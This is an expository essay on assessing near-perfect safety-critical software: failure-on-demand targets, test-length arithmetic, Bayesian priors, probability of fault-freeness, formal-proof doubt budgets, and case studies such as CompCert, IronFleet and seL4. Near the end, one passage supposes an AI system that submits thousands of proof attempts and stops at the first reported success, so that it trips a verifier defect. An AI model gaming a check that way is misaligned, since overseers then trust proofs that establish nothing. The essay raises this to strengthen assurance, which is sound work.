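# Building prior confidence in near-perfect software and in the error rates of learned systems

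## The failure rate to be shown, and how much of it testing can show

Software reliability assessment estimates how often a program will fail in use. A rough estimate is enough for most programs, because a failure means only a restart or an annoyed customer. But a small number of programs shut down nuclear reactors, move the control surfaces of airliners or keep trains apart, and their tolerable failure rate is too low to confirm by running them and counting failures. An assessor who has to approve such a program also needs a justified belief, before it goes into service, that it probably contains no dangerous defect. Trained neural networks call for a similar prior belief, but about how often the network errs, since few people would claim that it never does.

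Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) lists some requirements of its time. Civil transport aircraft had to stay below 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. A key computer in the American air traffic control system could be out of service for at most three seconds a year. A processor for urban trains had to have a failure probability below 10⁻¹² per hour. Mechanical engineers can reach demanding targets partly by over-engineering, because a part that survives twice the normal load will very likely survive the normal one. That inference depends on continuity, which software lacks. Two inputs that differ in one digit can send a program down entirely different paths, so good behaviour on one is little evidence of good behaviour on the other.

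### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

Software does not wear out, and a deterministic program that starts from the same internal state and receives the same input does the same thing every time. It still has a probability of failure because chance determines which inputs it receives and when. A *fault* is a defect in the design or code, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that follows when an input activates the fault. Once that input arrives, the failure is certain. Some faults are activated by almost any input, while others need a rare and specific combination (Rushby, 2009, *Software Verification and System Assurance*).

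A *demand* is an occasion when the system must respond, such as a request to shut down a reactor. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the demands that the system meets in real use. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. If a shutdown program mishandles only one combination of pressure and temperature, and that combination makes up one in 20,000 real demands, the pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁵. At a plant where the combination turns up ten times as often, the same program has a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

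Systems that act continuously, such as flight controls, have a *failure rate* per hour instead. This rate follows from the probability of failure per input. If a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt) when p is small. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used this to show how small p must be in a fast system. At ten inputs a second, keeping the probability of failure over a ten-hour flight to 10⁻⁹ requires a p of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

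Rushby uses a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This uncertainty is *aleatory*. It comes from chance in the world, and study cannot remove it. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair also has *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge. Many tosses will reduce it. For software, uncertainty about whether the next demand will cause a failure is aleatory, and uncertainty about the true pfd is epistemic. When an assessor says "I am 99% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴", the 10⁻⁴ is a bound on the chance of failure per demand, and the 99% is the assessor's confidence in that bound.

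### Where the targets come from

The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can be derived from a fleet's total flight hours and the number of ways its aircraft could fail catastrophically. Under American certification guidance, as Rushby quotes it, no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. A type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates 9.9 million flight hours, or roughly 10⁷. If hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each of ten subsystems, there are 100 in all. Dividing one failure over 10⁷ hours equally among the 100 conditions gives each a maximum rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

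The result meets the requirement with no margin. If all 100 conditions occurred at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would have about one catastrophe in its lifetime, on average. Littlewood and Strigini did a similar calculation for a single system. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a probability of about 0.1 that the system causes at least one catastrophic failure. Because each aircraft has many critical systems, they did not consider that requirement unreasonable.

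Road vehicles have a looser target. Human drivers in the United States have a bit over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. On his web page at SRI International, Rushby suggests five per billion for self-driving cars, which at an average of 20 miles an hour is about 10⁻⁷ per hour. A year of ordinary driving by a thousand cars, at about an hour a day each, could establish with statistical confidence only a rate a hundred times higher.

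Much of industry sets its targets in bands. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). The equipment makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs reproduce these levels, each of which covers a factor of ten. The standard uses the pfd for functions that face at most one demand a year, and a failure rate per hour for those that act more often. SIL 1, the least strict, allows a pfd between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹, and SIL 4 requires one between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

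*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, states the common position of eleven regulators and technical support organisations, including some from Canada, China and South Korea. They agree to treat with "extreme caution" any claim that a single software-based system has a pfd below 10⁻⁴, or fewer than 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per year, which is about where SIL 4 begins. They also refuse to let a designer support a strong claim by combining weak systems, for example four with a pfd of 10⁻¹ in place of one with 10⁻⁴. The 2026 edition adds that these positions still apply to machine learning.

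Actual requirements have gone well beyond that limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported a required pfd of 10⁻⁹ for the protection system of a proposed British reactor, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the one at Sizewell B twenty years earlier.

### How many tests without a failure

The simplest way to support a pfd claim is to draw demands at random from the operational profile, run them and see no failures. The number needed follows in three steps. If the true pfd is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a program with a pfd of p or worse to have little chance of slipping through, say at most 1 − C, where C is the *confidence level*. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

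n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so about 3/p tests are needed at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. The table applies the formula to the highest pfd that qualifies for each integrity level.

| Level | pfd (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent demands) | Failure-free tests, 95% | Failure-free tests, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 44 |
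| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A claim of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence thus requires about 46,000 demands, which the regulators round to 50,000. If each simulated demand takes one minute, testing takes about a month. Rushby also puts the practical limit of such testing at about 10⁻⁴ and notes that assessors have tested a reactor protection system this way.

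The arithmetic depends on assumptions that the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists. The tests must reflect real operating conditions and be independent of one another, the *oracle* (whatever decides if a response was right) must catch every failure, and the campaign must produce no failures. For a reactor, realistic tests mean temperatures and pressures that change as they would in a real accident, so the tester may need a plant simulator, which itself needs validation. Computing power has become much cheaper since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that very long simulated campaigns had become feasible. They added that after ten million clean runs, a flaw in the test equipment or the oracle may be a more likely explanation of the clean record than a tiny pfd.

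At the reliability levels aviation requires, testing would take too long even with a perfect oracle. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. One copy on test would take an average of 1,141,550 years to fail for the first time, and ten copies running side by side would take 114,155 years. Later authors often repeat the second figure as "114,000 years". It is also the average wait for a single copy with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because Butler and Finelli's target is ten times stricter, at 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. In either case, 114,155 years is an average waiting time and has no confidence level attached. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence, one copy would have to run without failure for 4.6 × 10⁹ hours, or about 526,000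 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives so few inputs in service that a test bench can run through a lifetime of them quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. They set the case aside because real-time controllers receive inputs far more often. Protection systems that face a handful of demands in a decade come much closer to it, which is why testing can show a pfd of 10⁻⁴ but not a flight-control failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

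Fixing faults as testing finds them does not close the gap either. Large faults, the ones that many inputs activate, show up early, and the small ones that remain are slow to appear. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the ratio of total test time to the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 22 after the 40th failure to 70 after the 130th, so each further gain in reliability required proportionally more testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to failure data from six experimental programs and extended it to the aviation target. Removing just the last fault necessary to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. That calculation assumes that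 every repair works, but a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

### What a clean record does to an assessor's belief

The test-length formula limits how often a bad program would pass. The people who depend on a particular program want to know the probability that it will run for the next year without failing, which the formula does not give. To calculate that probability, the assessor needs Bayesian reasoning. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the program has run. Observed behaviour then turns the prior into a *posterior* by giving more weight to the rates that made the observations likely.

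Littlewood and Strigini worked this out for a program with an unknown constant failure rate that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They described the prior with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The probability of surviving a further t hours is then

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

In their treatment, a = 1 and b = 0 represent an observer with no prior knowledge, and the expression reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so 1,000 hours without failure give even odds of another 1,000. They give 90% confidence in only the next 111 hours, and 99% confidence in only the next ten. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours to the first failure, this observer would already have to have seen 10⁹ hours without one.

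The same formula shows how much the prior has to contribute. With a = 1, the median time to failure is b before testing and b + t₀ after it, so the test adds only its own length to the median. An assessor who wants a median of a million hours and can test for only a thousand must therefore believe before testing that the median is already 999,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with an example of that size. They acknowledged that one can object to the gamma distribution or to this way of representing ignorance, but a different choice would not make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

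In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected some later authors' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a universal lower limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on the pfd one can claim. The limit depends on the system, the evidence one can collect about it and what engineers know about systems of its kind. A protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system is a very different case from a national air traffic network.

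### Claiming that the software has no faults

Standards have mostly responded to the gap by prescribing how to develop the software. DO-178B, the guidelines for airborne software current when Rushby wrote, set 57 assurance objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 for "hazardous" and 66 for "catastrophic". System-level analysis associates those three categories with failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. Rushby asks how eight more objectives could make software a hundred times more reliable, and how one further objective, a stricter rule on how thoroughly tests must exercise the code's decisions, could do so again. Nobody has shown that the added objectives have these effects. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) see no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure rate from a list of precautions, since even a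 reliable count of the remaining faults would not show how often inputs activate them.

Rushby credits Littlewood with a better use for the same evidence, which is to support a probability that the software has no faults. Careful specification, inspection and proof all aim at that result. Software is *fault-free*, or "perfect" in some authors' usage, if it contains no fault that could cause a failure of the kind at issue, so its pfd is exactly zero. Any given program either is fault-free or is not, so "90% probably fault-free" expresses epistemic uncertainty. Rushby also offers a more concrete reading, in which the probability is the fraction of fault-free programs among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same task with comparable methods.

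A bound on failure follows from the formula for total probability. Split the chance of failure on a random demand into two cases:

P(fails) = P(fails | fault-free) × P(fault-free) + P(fails | not fault-free) × P(not fault-free).

The first product is zero, because fault-free software does not fail. In the second, the conditional probability cannot exceed 1. Hence

P(fails) ≤ P(not fault-free).

The right-hand side is the *probability of imperfection*. For a single demand the bound is too weak to be useful, since 90% confidence in fault-freeness only caps the pfd at 0.1. But the bound doesn't depend on the number of demands, so the same 0.1 caps the probability of any failure over a year, a fleet's lifetime or any longer period. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will meet 10,000 independent demands in its life. One way to be 90% sure that it survives them all is to show a pfd of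 10⁻⁵, which by testing alone takes about 460,000 failure-free runs at 99% confidence. A justified 90% probability of fault-freeness gives the same assurance.

Such a claim also remains valid when a different customer uses the program. The shutdown program's pfd was ten times higher at the second plant because the operational profile differed. A program without faults has a pfd of zero under both profiles, as long as the range of possible demands and the required responses stay the same.

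Few regulators would accept the bound alone, because it doesn't limit how often the software would fail in the other 10% of cases. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine avionics with a 90% chance of being fault-free which, if faulty, would fail on one flight in a hundred. The avionics would nominally meet the requirement that no catastrophe be expected in the life of the fleet, but the probability of failure on the first flight would be one in a thousand. The assessor therefore also needs evidence that a faulty version would seldom fail, which testing can supply. If the mean pfd of a faulty version were 10⁻³, the overall pfd would be 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴.

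Rushby warns that this multiplication needs care, because an assessor's beliefs about whether faults exist and about how bad they would be may well be correlated, and then the product of the two averages is wrong. Assuming that faulty software always fails avoids the problem but gives a very pessimistic result. Strigini and Povyakalo instead combine the claim with a record of failure-free operation, using the least favourable prior consistent with the claim.

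"Fault-free" also differs from "correct". A program is correct if it meets its written specification. Fault-freeness, as Rushby, and Strigini and Povyakalo, use the word for safety-critical systems, concerns behaviour that is actually unsafe, so it includes a judgement that the requirements were right. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a program that misspells a word in its maintenance log violates its specification but may still be fault-free for safety.

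The opposite case, in which software meets its requirements but is unsafe, is more serious. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing made it depend on a single sensor, which appears to have been faulty in two fatal crashes. Rushby wrote on his SRI International page, while the investigations were still open, that as far as anyone knew the software behaved correctly according to its requirements. A subcontractor who had promised only to meet the written specification could therefore have claimed success, even though an assessor of the aircraft's safety could not have called the program fault-free.

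## Turn a formal proof into a probability that the software is fault-free

A mathematical proof is the most direct reason an engineer can offer for 90% confidence that a program is fault-free. In *formal verification*, engineers express the program and its required behaviour as statements in logic, and a software tool constructs or checks a proof that the program behaves as required. The proof does not come with an error rate, so an assessor who wants to use it in a probabilistic safety argument has to estimate how likely it is that something went wrong in the verification. Rushby attempted such an estimate in his 2009 paper.

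### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A successful verification supports the claim that a particular model of the program meets a particular specification under particular assumptions. The model may be an abstract algorithm, a detailed design or the executable code. The specification may require only that the program never reads outside an array, or it may define the correct output for every input. The assumptions cover whatever the program relies on, such as the range of a sensor or the behaviour of the processor.

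For a reactor shutdown program, the theorem might be that the program issues a shutdown command within two cycles whenever the pressure reading exceeds its limit. The proof covers every possible reading, including combinations too rare to appear in 50,000 random demands. It doesn't cover whether the reading matches the pressure in the vessel, whether the limit is correct, or whether the compiled program on the plant's computer behaves like the model used in the proof.

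### What can still be wrong, and what engineers do about it

Rushby thinks incorrect requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, but he leaves them out of his estimate. He expects that software claimed to be fault-free will be small and simple, typically a monitor or backup that guards against failures of a larger program. Such software takes its requirements directly from the safety case, the argument that the whole system is safe. An error there would undermine the certification of the whole system, so he does not count it against the proof of one program.

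That is a fair way to judge formal verification, but whether software is fault-free also depends on its requirements being right, as the MCAS case suggests. The assessor's total therefore has to include a separate allowance for wrong requirements.

A specification can also contradict itself. Suppose one axiom states that the pressure sensor always returns a positive number, and another states that a failed sensor returns −1. If a sensor can fail, the two conflict, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction, including a theorem that the reactor always shuts down. Engineers can prevent this by building the specification only from definitions of an approved form, which keeps it consistent as long as the underlying logic is. Some specifications also need axioms, usually to state assumptions about the world. Engineers can show that these axioms are consistent by using definitions to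 construct a concrete object that satisfies all of them, since no object can satisfy contradictory axioms.

A consistent specification may still be wrong. If someone writes "greater than" where the requirement was "at least", the prover will accept a program with the same mistake. Rushby considers this the main hazard of formal work. He cites an exercise in which researchers ran mechanical analysis on specifications written without it, some of them industrially significant, and found flaws in most. He recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove theorems that should follow from it and looking for counterexamples to statements that should not. For the shutdown program, one theorem that should follow might be that a further rise in pressure never cancels a shutdown. Engineers can also execute some specifications and watch what they do. Some provers list every axiom and definition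 on which a theorem depends, so reviewers know what to check.

An error in a specification does no harm unless the proof relies on it. Other people have found flaws in some of Rushby's specifications, and he reports that none invalidated a theorem.

The running program may also differ from the verified model. Engineers may verify an algorithm in a mathematical notation and then translate it into C by hand. The proof may treat a square root as exact although the processor rounds it. A project that uses several analysis tools may find that they interpret the same notation differently, or that none of them checked some property. A few research projects have verified whole stacks of software and hardware, but most applications depend on a platform that is trusted only because it has been widely used and tested. Rushby recommends verifying as much as is practicable and then testing the compiled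 program on the real platform. A tool can generate the test cases from the most detailed formal specification, which also serves as the oracle. A failure this late would cast doubt on the whole assurance argument.

The prover may also be unsound, meaning that it accepts a false theorem. Non-specialists tend to worry about this most, and provers are often far more complex than the programs they check. In LCF-style provers, only a small kernel of code can apply the basic rules of logic. A bug elsewhere in the prover may make a valid proof fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, one such prover, has about 400 lines, and a strengthened version of HOL Light proved it sound. The strengthening was necessary because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sound prover cannot prove its own soundness. Alternatively, an untrusted prover can write a log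 of its steps for a small independent checker to replay. Rushby knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had reached wider use.

### A budget for the remaining doubt

With requirements excluded and inconsistency eliminated, three doubts remain. Rushby attaches numbers to them for a system in which the verified program needs a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. He believes that thorough challenges could justify a figure of that order for mistaken formalisation, and that testing and other scrutiny could justify a similar figure for incompleteness. For the prover he allows 10⁻⁵ or less, provided that it has a trusted kernel or independent checkers. Adding them gives

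P(not fault-free) ≤ 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The sum is an upper bound even if the doubts are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several things is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. It is about twice the 10⁻⁴ Rushby was aiming for, but the difference matters little because each term is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The condition that the safety requirements are correct matters far more. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that they are wrong, the total rises to about 1.02%, nearly all of it from the term Rushby left out.

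These figures are unmeasured judgements, and Rushby doesn't claim otherwise. In the body of the paper, he writes that he cannot suggest a specific contribution for each hazard, so he ranks the hazards by relative importance from personal experience. He gives the numbers at the end to make the proposal concrete. He leaves open whether assessors could ever credibly claim 10⁻⁶, which some single-channel systems might need.

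An assessor cannot check the figure of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ directly, for the same reason that testing cannot confirm 10⁻⁹. If the probability of imperfection is the fraction of comparable programs that are faulty, this figure means about one in 4,800. Applying the test-length formula to programs instead of tests, an assessor would need some 14,300 comparable verified programs, all known to be fault-free, to support it at 95% confidence. No such collection exists, but a handful of verified systems have been examined closely, and they at least show where faults occur.

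### CompCert and the random programs

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one can introduce errors into a program that has been proved correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program computes and prints a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler was probably faulty.

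The comparison works only if every program has a single correct meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a compiler may do anything. It also listed 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several permitted results. Csmith avoids or neutralises all of these behaviours by analysing the code as it generates it and adding run-time checks.

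Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. These included 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two big open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the source program. Csmith found bugs there too. Version 1.6 mistranslated a one-line function that compares −1 with a value that is either 0 or 1, so the function returned 0 instead of 1. That bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. In two other cases CompCert generated PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit, on the assumption that the assembler,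 the next tool in the chain, would reject such numbers, which it did. The researchers also found a few crashes.

In Rushby's budget, the front-end bugs count as incompleteness and the PowerPC bugs as a mistaken formalisation. The researchers found no errors in CompCert's "middle end", the stage that rearranges and optimises the code, although they had found bugs in that stage of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to their reports. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no errors that produced wrong code, after about six years of processor time.

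This is impressive, but in 2011 Csmith generated no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so it did not test the whole language. Differential testing would also miss an error that all the compilers shared. Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later wrote on his blog that one could gain confidence in CompCert either by checking details, such as whether its developers had formalised C and the x86 processor correctly, or by taking a different approach, such as more differential testing.

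### Three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers, and these three are meant to keep copies of data consistent across machines. IronFleet and Verdi are meant to do so even when a machine crashes. The protocols are notoriously hard to implement, which makes them attractive targets for proof.

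For more than eight months, the researchers read the code and documentation, wrote test cases, and simulated awkward but permitted network and disk behaviour, such as duplicated messages and half-finished writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they found 16 bugs in all.

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Unproved connecting code | Protocol |
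|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |

The connecting code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, links the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, periodically saved a snapshot of its data but truncated the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's verified algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so one lost message could hide later updates from users indefinitely.

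One of Verdi's bugs came from code that a tool had generated from the verified program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and then tried to catch up, a function on another server called itself so many times that the server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The theorem remained true because the logic used to prove it places no limit on stack memory.

The bugs in IronFleet's tools make Rushby's smallest term, the 10⁻⁵ for the prover, harder to defend. The build script started the verifier for each file and looked for errors in its output. If the prover crashed, the script stopped reading before it reached the crash message and reported success. It would then have accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. Such a crash was a realistic possibility, because the distributed copy of the prover came with incompatible libraries and could not start. The part of the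 verifier that reasons about proofs was not at fault, so the 10⁻⁵ is defensible only if the assessor has checked everything between the prover and the reported result. Fonseca and colleagues recommend a simple test in which the tools are given a program that should fail, in the same environment that will build the final product.

They tested specifications in a similar way. They disabled the IronFleet code that stops a server from carrying out a repeated request twice, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification had never required that protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as an error. Either way, a customer who relied on the theorem for that protection would have been mistaken.

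To see what the proofs had prevented, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers caution against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But a search aimed partly at finding protocol bugs found none in the three verified systems, which suggests that the proofs worked.

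### What seL4's proofs leave out

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a small operating-system core that keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with one another. Its developers completed a machine-checked proof about its C code on 29 July 2009. They have continued to publish both its assumptions and its faults, which makes it a useful long-running case.

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of code that starts the kernel are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as their model predicts, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. On some processor types they no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool verifies its output. Consistent with Rushby's ranking, they worry little about the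 prover and advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about the assumptions first.

For years, the serious faults that the seL4 project disclosed were in kernel configurations that nobody had verified. Version 13.0.0 fixed a crash in a multi-core Arm configuration, and version 14.0.0 fixed a crash that had been present since version 4.0.0 in an unverified x86 configuration (seL4 project, 2024).

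In July 2026 the seL4 project (2026) disclosed a critical fault in every release before version 16.0.0, which also affected verified configurations on 32-bit Arm processors. A program could keep an outdated permission for a page of memory that was no longer mapped, then ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped, so it crashed. The proof did not exclude this because the developers had assumed that the cache operations were correct. They had also assumed that the code that switches between programs was correct, and a less severe fault in that code affected verified configurations too.

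The crash can happen in a product only if its programs hold certain permissions. According to the release notes, systems built with two of the project's own frameworks do not give their components those permissions. The same kernel could therefore be fault-free in one system and faulty in another, because the two systems can make different demands on it.

### From bug counts to a probability of imperfection

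The five products do badly against Rushby's budget. CompCert, Verdi, Chapar and seL4 each contained at least one fault that could cause wrong behaviour in use, while IronFleet's bugs were all in its specification and tools. If each product had had a probability of imperfection of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, the chance of finding even one faulty product among the five would have been about one in a thousand.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rushby, because he had in mind small monitors that engineers had verified comprehensively and then tested thoroughly on the real platform. Three of these products were research prototypes with connecting code written specifically for them. So the record rules out his figure for a complete product with a large unproved part, but provides little evidence about small, thoroughly tested monitors.

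The proved parts did better, since none of the faults described above contradicted a proved theorem. But five clean results are a very small sample. If q is the fraction of verified cores that contain a fault, the chance that five random ones are all clean is (1 − q)⁵. This falls to 5% when q reaches 0.45, so we can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below 45%. This bound also assumes that the researchers would have found any fault in the five cores.

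The 16 bugs, or the 325, give no more evidence than the five products, because a probability of imperfection concerns whether a program has any fault at all. Verdi counts as imperfect whether it has eight known faults or one, and once its developers have repaired them, the assessor has a new program with an unknown number left. A hole in a proof also isn't necessarily a fault in the program. The specification and tool bugs in IronFleet weakened the reason for trusting the servers without making them misbehave.

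Bug counts also depend on how hard people searched for bugs. Yang and colleagues point out that they could make a compiler's crash rate as high as they liked by generating more programs that trigger a known bug. Their random programs do not follow the operational profile of any real user. The number of bugs is also a poor guide to how often they cause failures. In a run of a million random programs, LLVM versions 2.2 and 2.3 each failed 22 distinct internal checks, but version 2.2 crashed on 4.7% of the programs and version 2.3 on 0.9%.

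The record is better used to decide which terms in the budget should be large. Suppose a safety monitor has a verified core and a few hundred lines of unproved code that read the sensors. After testing that code, the assessor might still give it a 5% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and add 1% for wrong requirements. With Rushby's 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the core, the total comes to about 6%, and replacing the prover with a perfect one would reduce it by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The resulting 94% probability of being fault-free is far lower than it seemed from the proof alone, but it would still be a valuable claim about a system's whole lifetime.

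### If AI makes proofs cheap

The first proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and the effort required is a large part of why so little software has a proof. AI systems that write programs and proofs could change this. The studies above all concern proofs that people directed, so the points below about the budget are based on how proof checking works.

A sound checker applies the same rules to every step of a proof, whoever wrote it. But who wrote the proof may matter for the tools around the checker. Fonseca and colleagues remark that the correctness of verification tools becomes more important if the programmer is an adversary. An AI system could have a similar effect without being hostile. If it submits thousands of attempts and stops at the first reported success, it is quite likely to trigger a defect like the one in IronFleet's build script.

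Incompleteness should shrink, because engineers could verify the connecting code and start-up code that they now leave to testing. AI companies have already looked at such code. In a later release, 17.0.0, the seL4 project fixed problems in unverified configurations and in parts of verified ones that the proofs do not cover. It thanked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for reporting a number of them. It is unclear from the announcement whether an AI model found them.

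If more of the code were formally verified, a larger share of the remaining risk would lie in the specification. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that formal specifications are rarely complete, and that production code is only as sound as the assumptions of the people or language models that implement it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the IronFleet and seL4 cases support both points.

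The risk from the specification could also grow in absolute terms. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component fails only if the program contains an error and the specification or the tools contain a matching error that hides it. Two people working separately will rarely make matching errors. If one AI model writes both the specification and the program from the same English request, a single misunderstanding can put matching errors in both, and the proof will still succeed. An assessor should then assign mistaken formalisation a probability much higher than 10⁻⁴ unless someone else has challenged the specification. For human teams, Fonseca and colleagues already recommended that developers who did not write the specification should write its tests.

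## Weigh the development process and the record of earlier products

The safety monitor described above had a 5% allowance for a few hundred lines of unproved code, and no proof could justify that figure. Most critical software has no proof at all, so a similar allowance has to cover the whole program. Assessors set it by looking at how the developers worked and how their earlier products behaved in service. *Process evidence* is evidence about how people developed and checked a program, rather than how it behaved in use.

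### What the DO-178 guidelines require

The airborne software guidelines DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011. Both versions consist mainly of objectives that developers must show they have met. For example, every requirement must trace to code and to tests, and reviewers must have checked the code against its design. The evidence includes plans, review records, test results and records of which software version the developers tested. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives the counts for DO-178C in the table. "With independence" means that someone other than the developer must do the checking.

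| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | With independence (DO-178C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | 5 |

In version C, Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but 12 more of its objectives need an independent check. The levels therefore differ mainly in how much of the checking must be independent.

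For a system to do what its customer intended, the requirements must capture the intention, the assumptions about the world must hold, the specification must satisfy the requirements, and the program must satisfy the specification. DO-178C covers only the last two conditions. Separate guidelines, ARP 4754A, cover the design of aircraft systems, and Rushby writes on his SRI International page that the flaws in the 737 MAX's MCAS function were at that level.

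### MC/DC in a decision with three conditions

In version B, the one extra objective at Level A is a test coverage rule called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. Suppose the shutdown program must stop the reactor if the reactor is at power and either the pressure or the temperature is too high. This decision has three conditions, so there are eight combinations of true and false.

At Level C, the tests must run every statement at least once, and one test that triggers a shutdown may be enough. At Level B, the decision must also come out both true and false, which takes two tests. MC/DC also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome on its own, and four tests are enough for that here.

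| Test | At power | Pressure high | Temperature high | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the reactor is at power, tests 1 and 3 only in the pressure, and tests 3 and 4 only in the temperature. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

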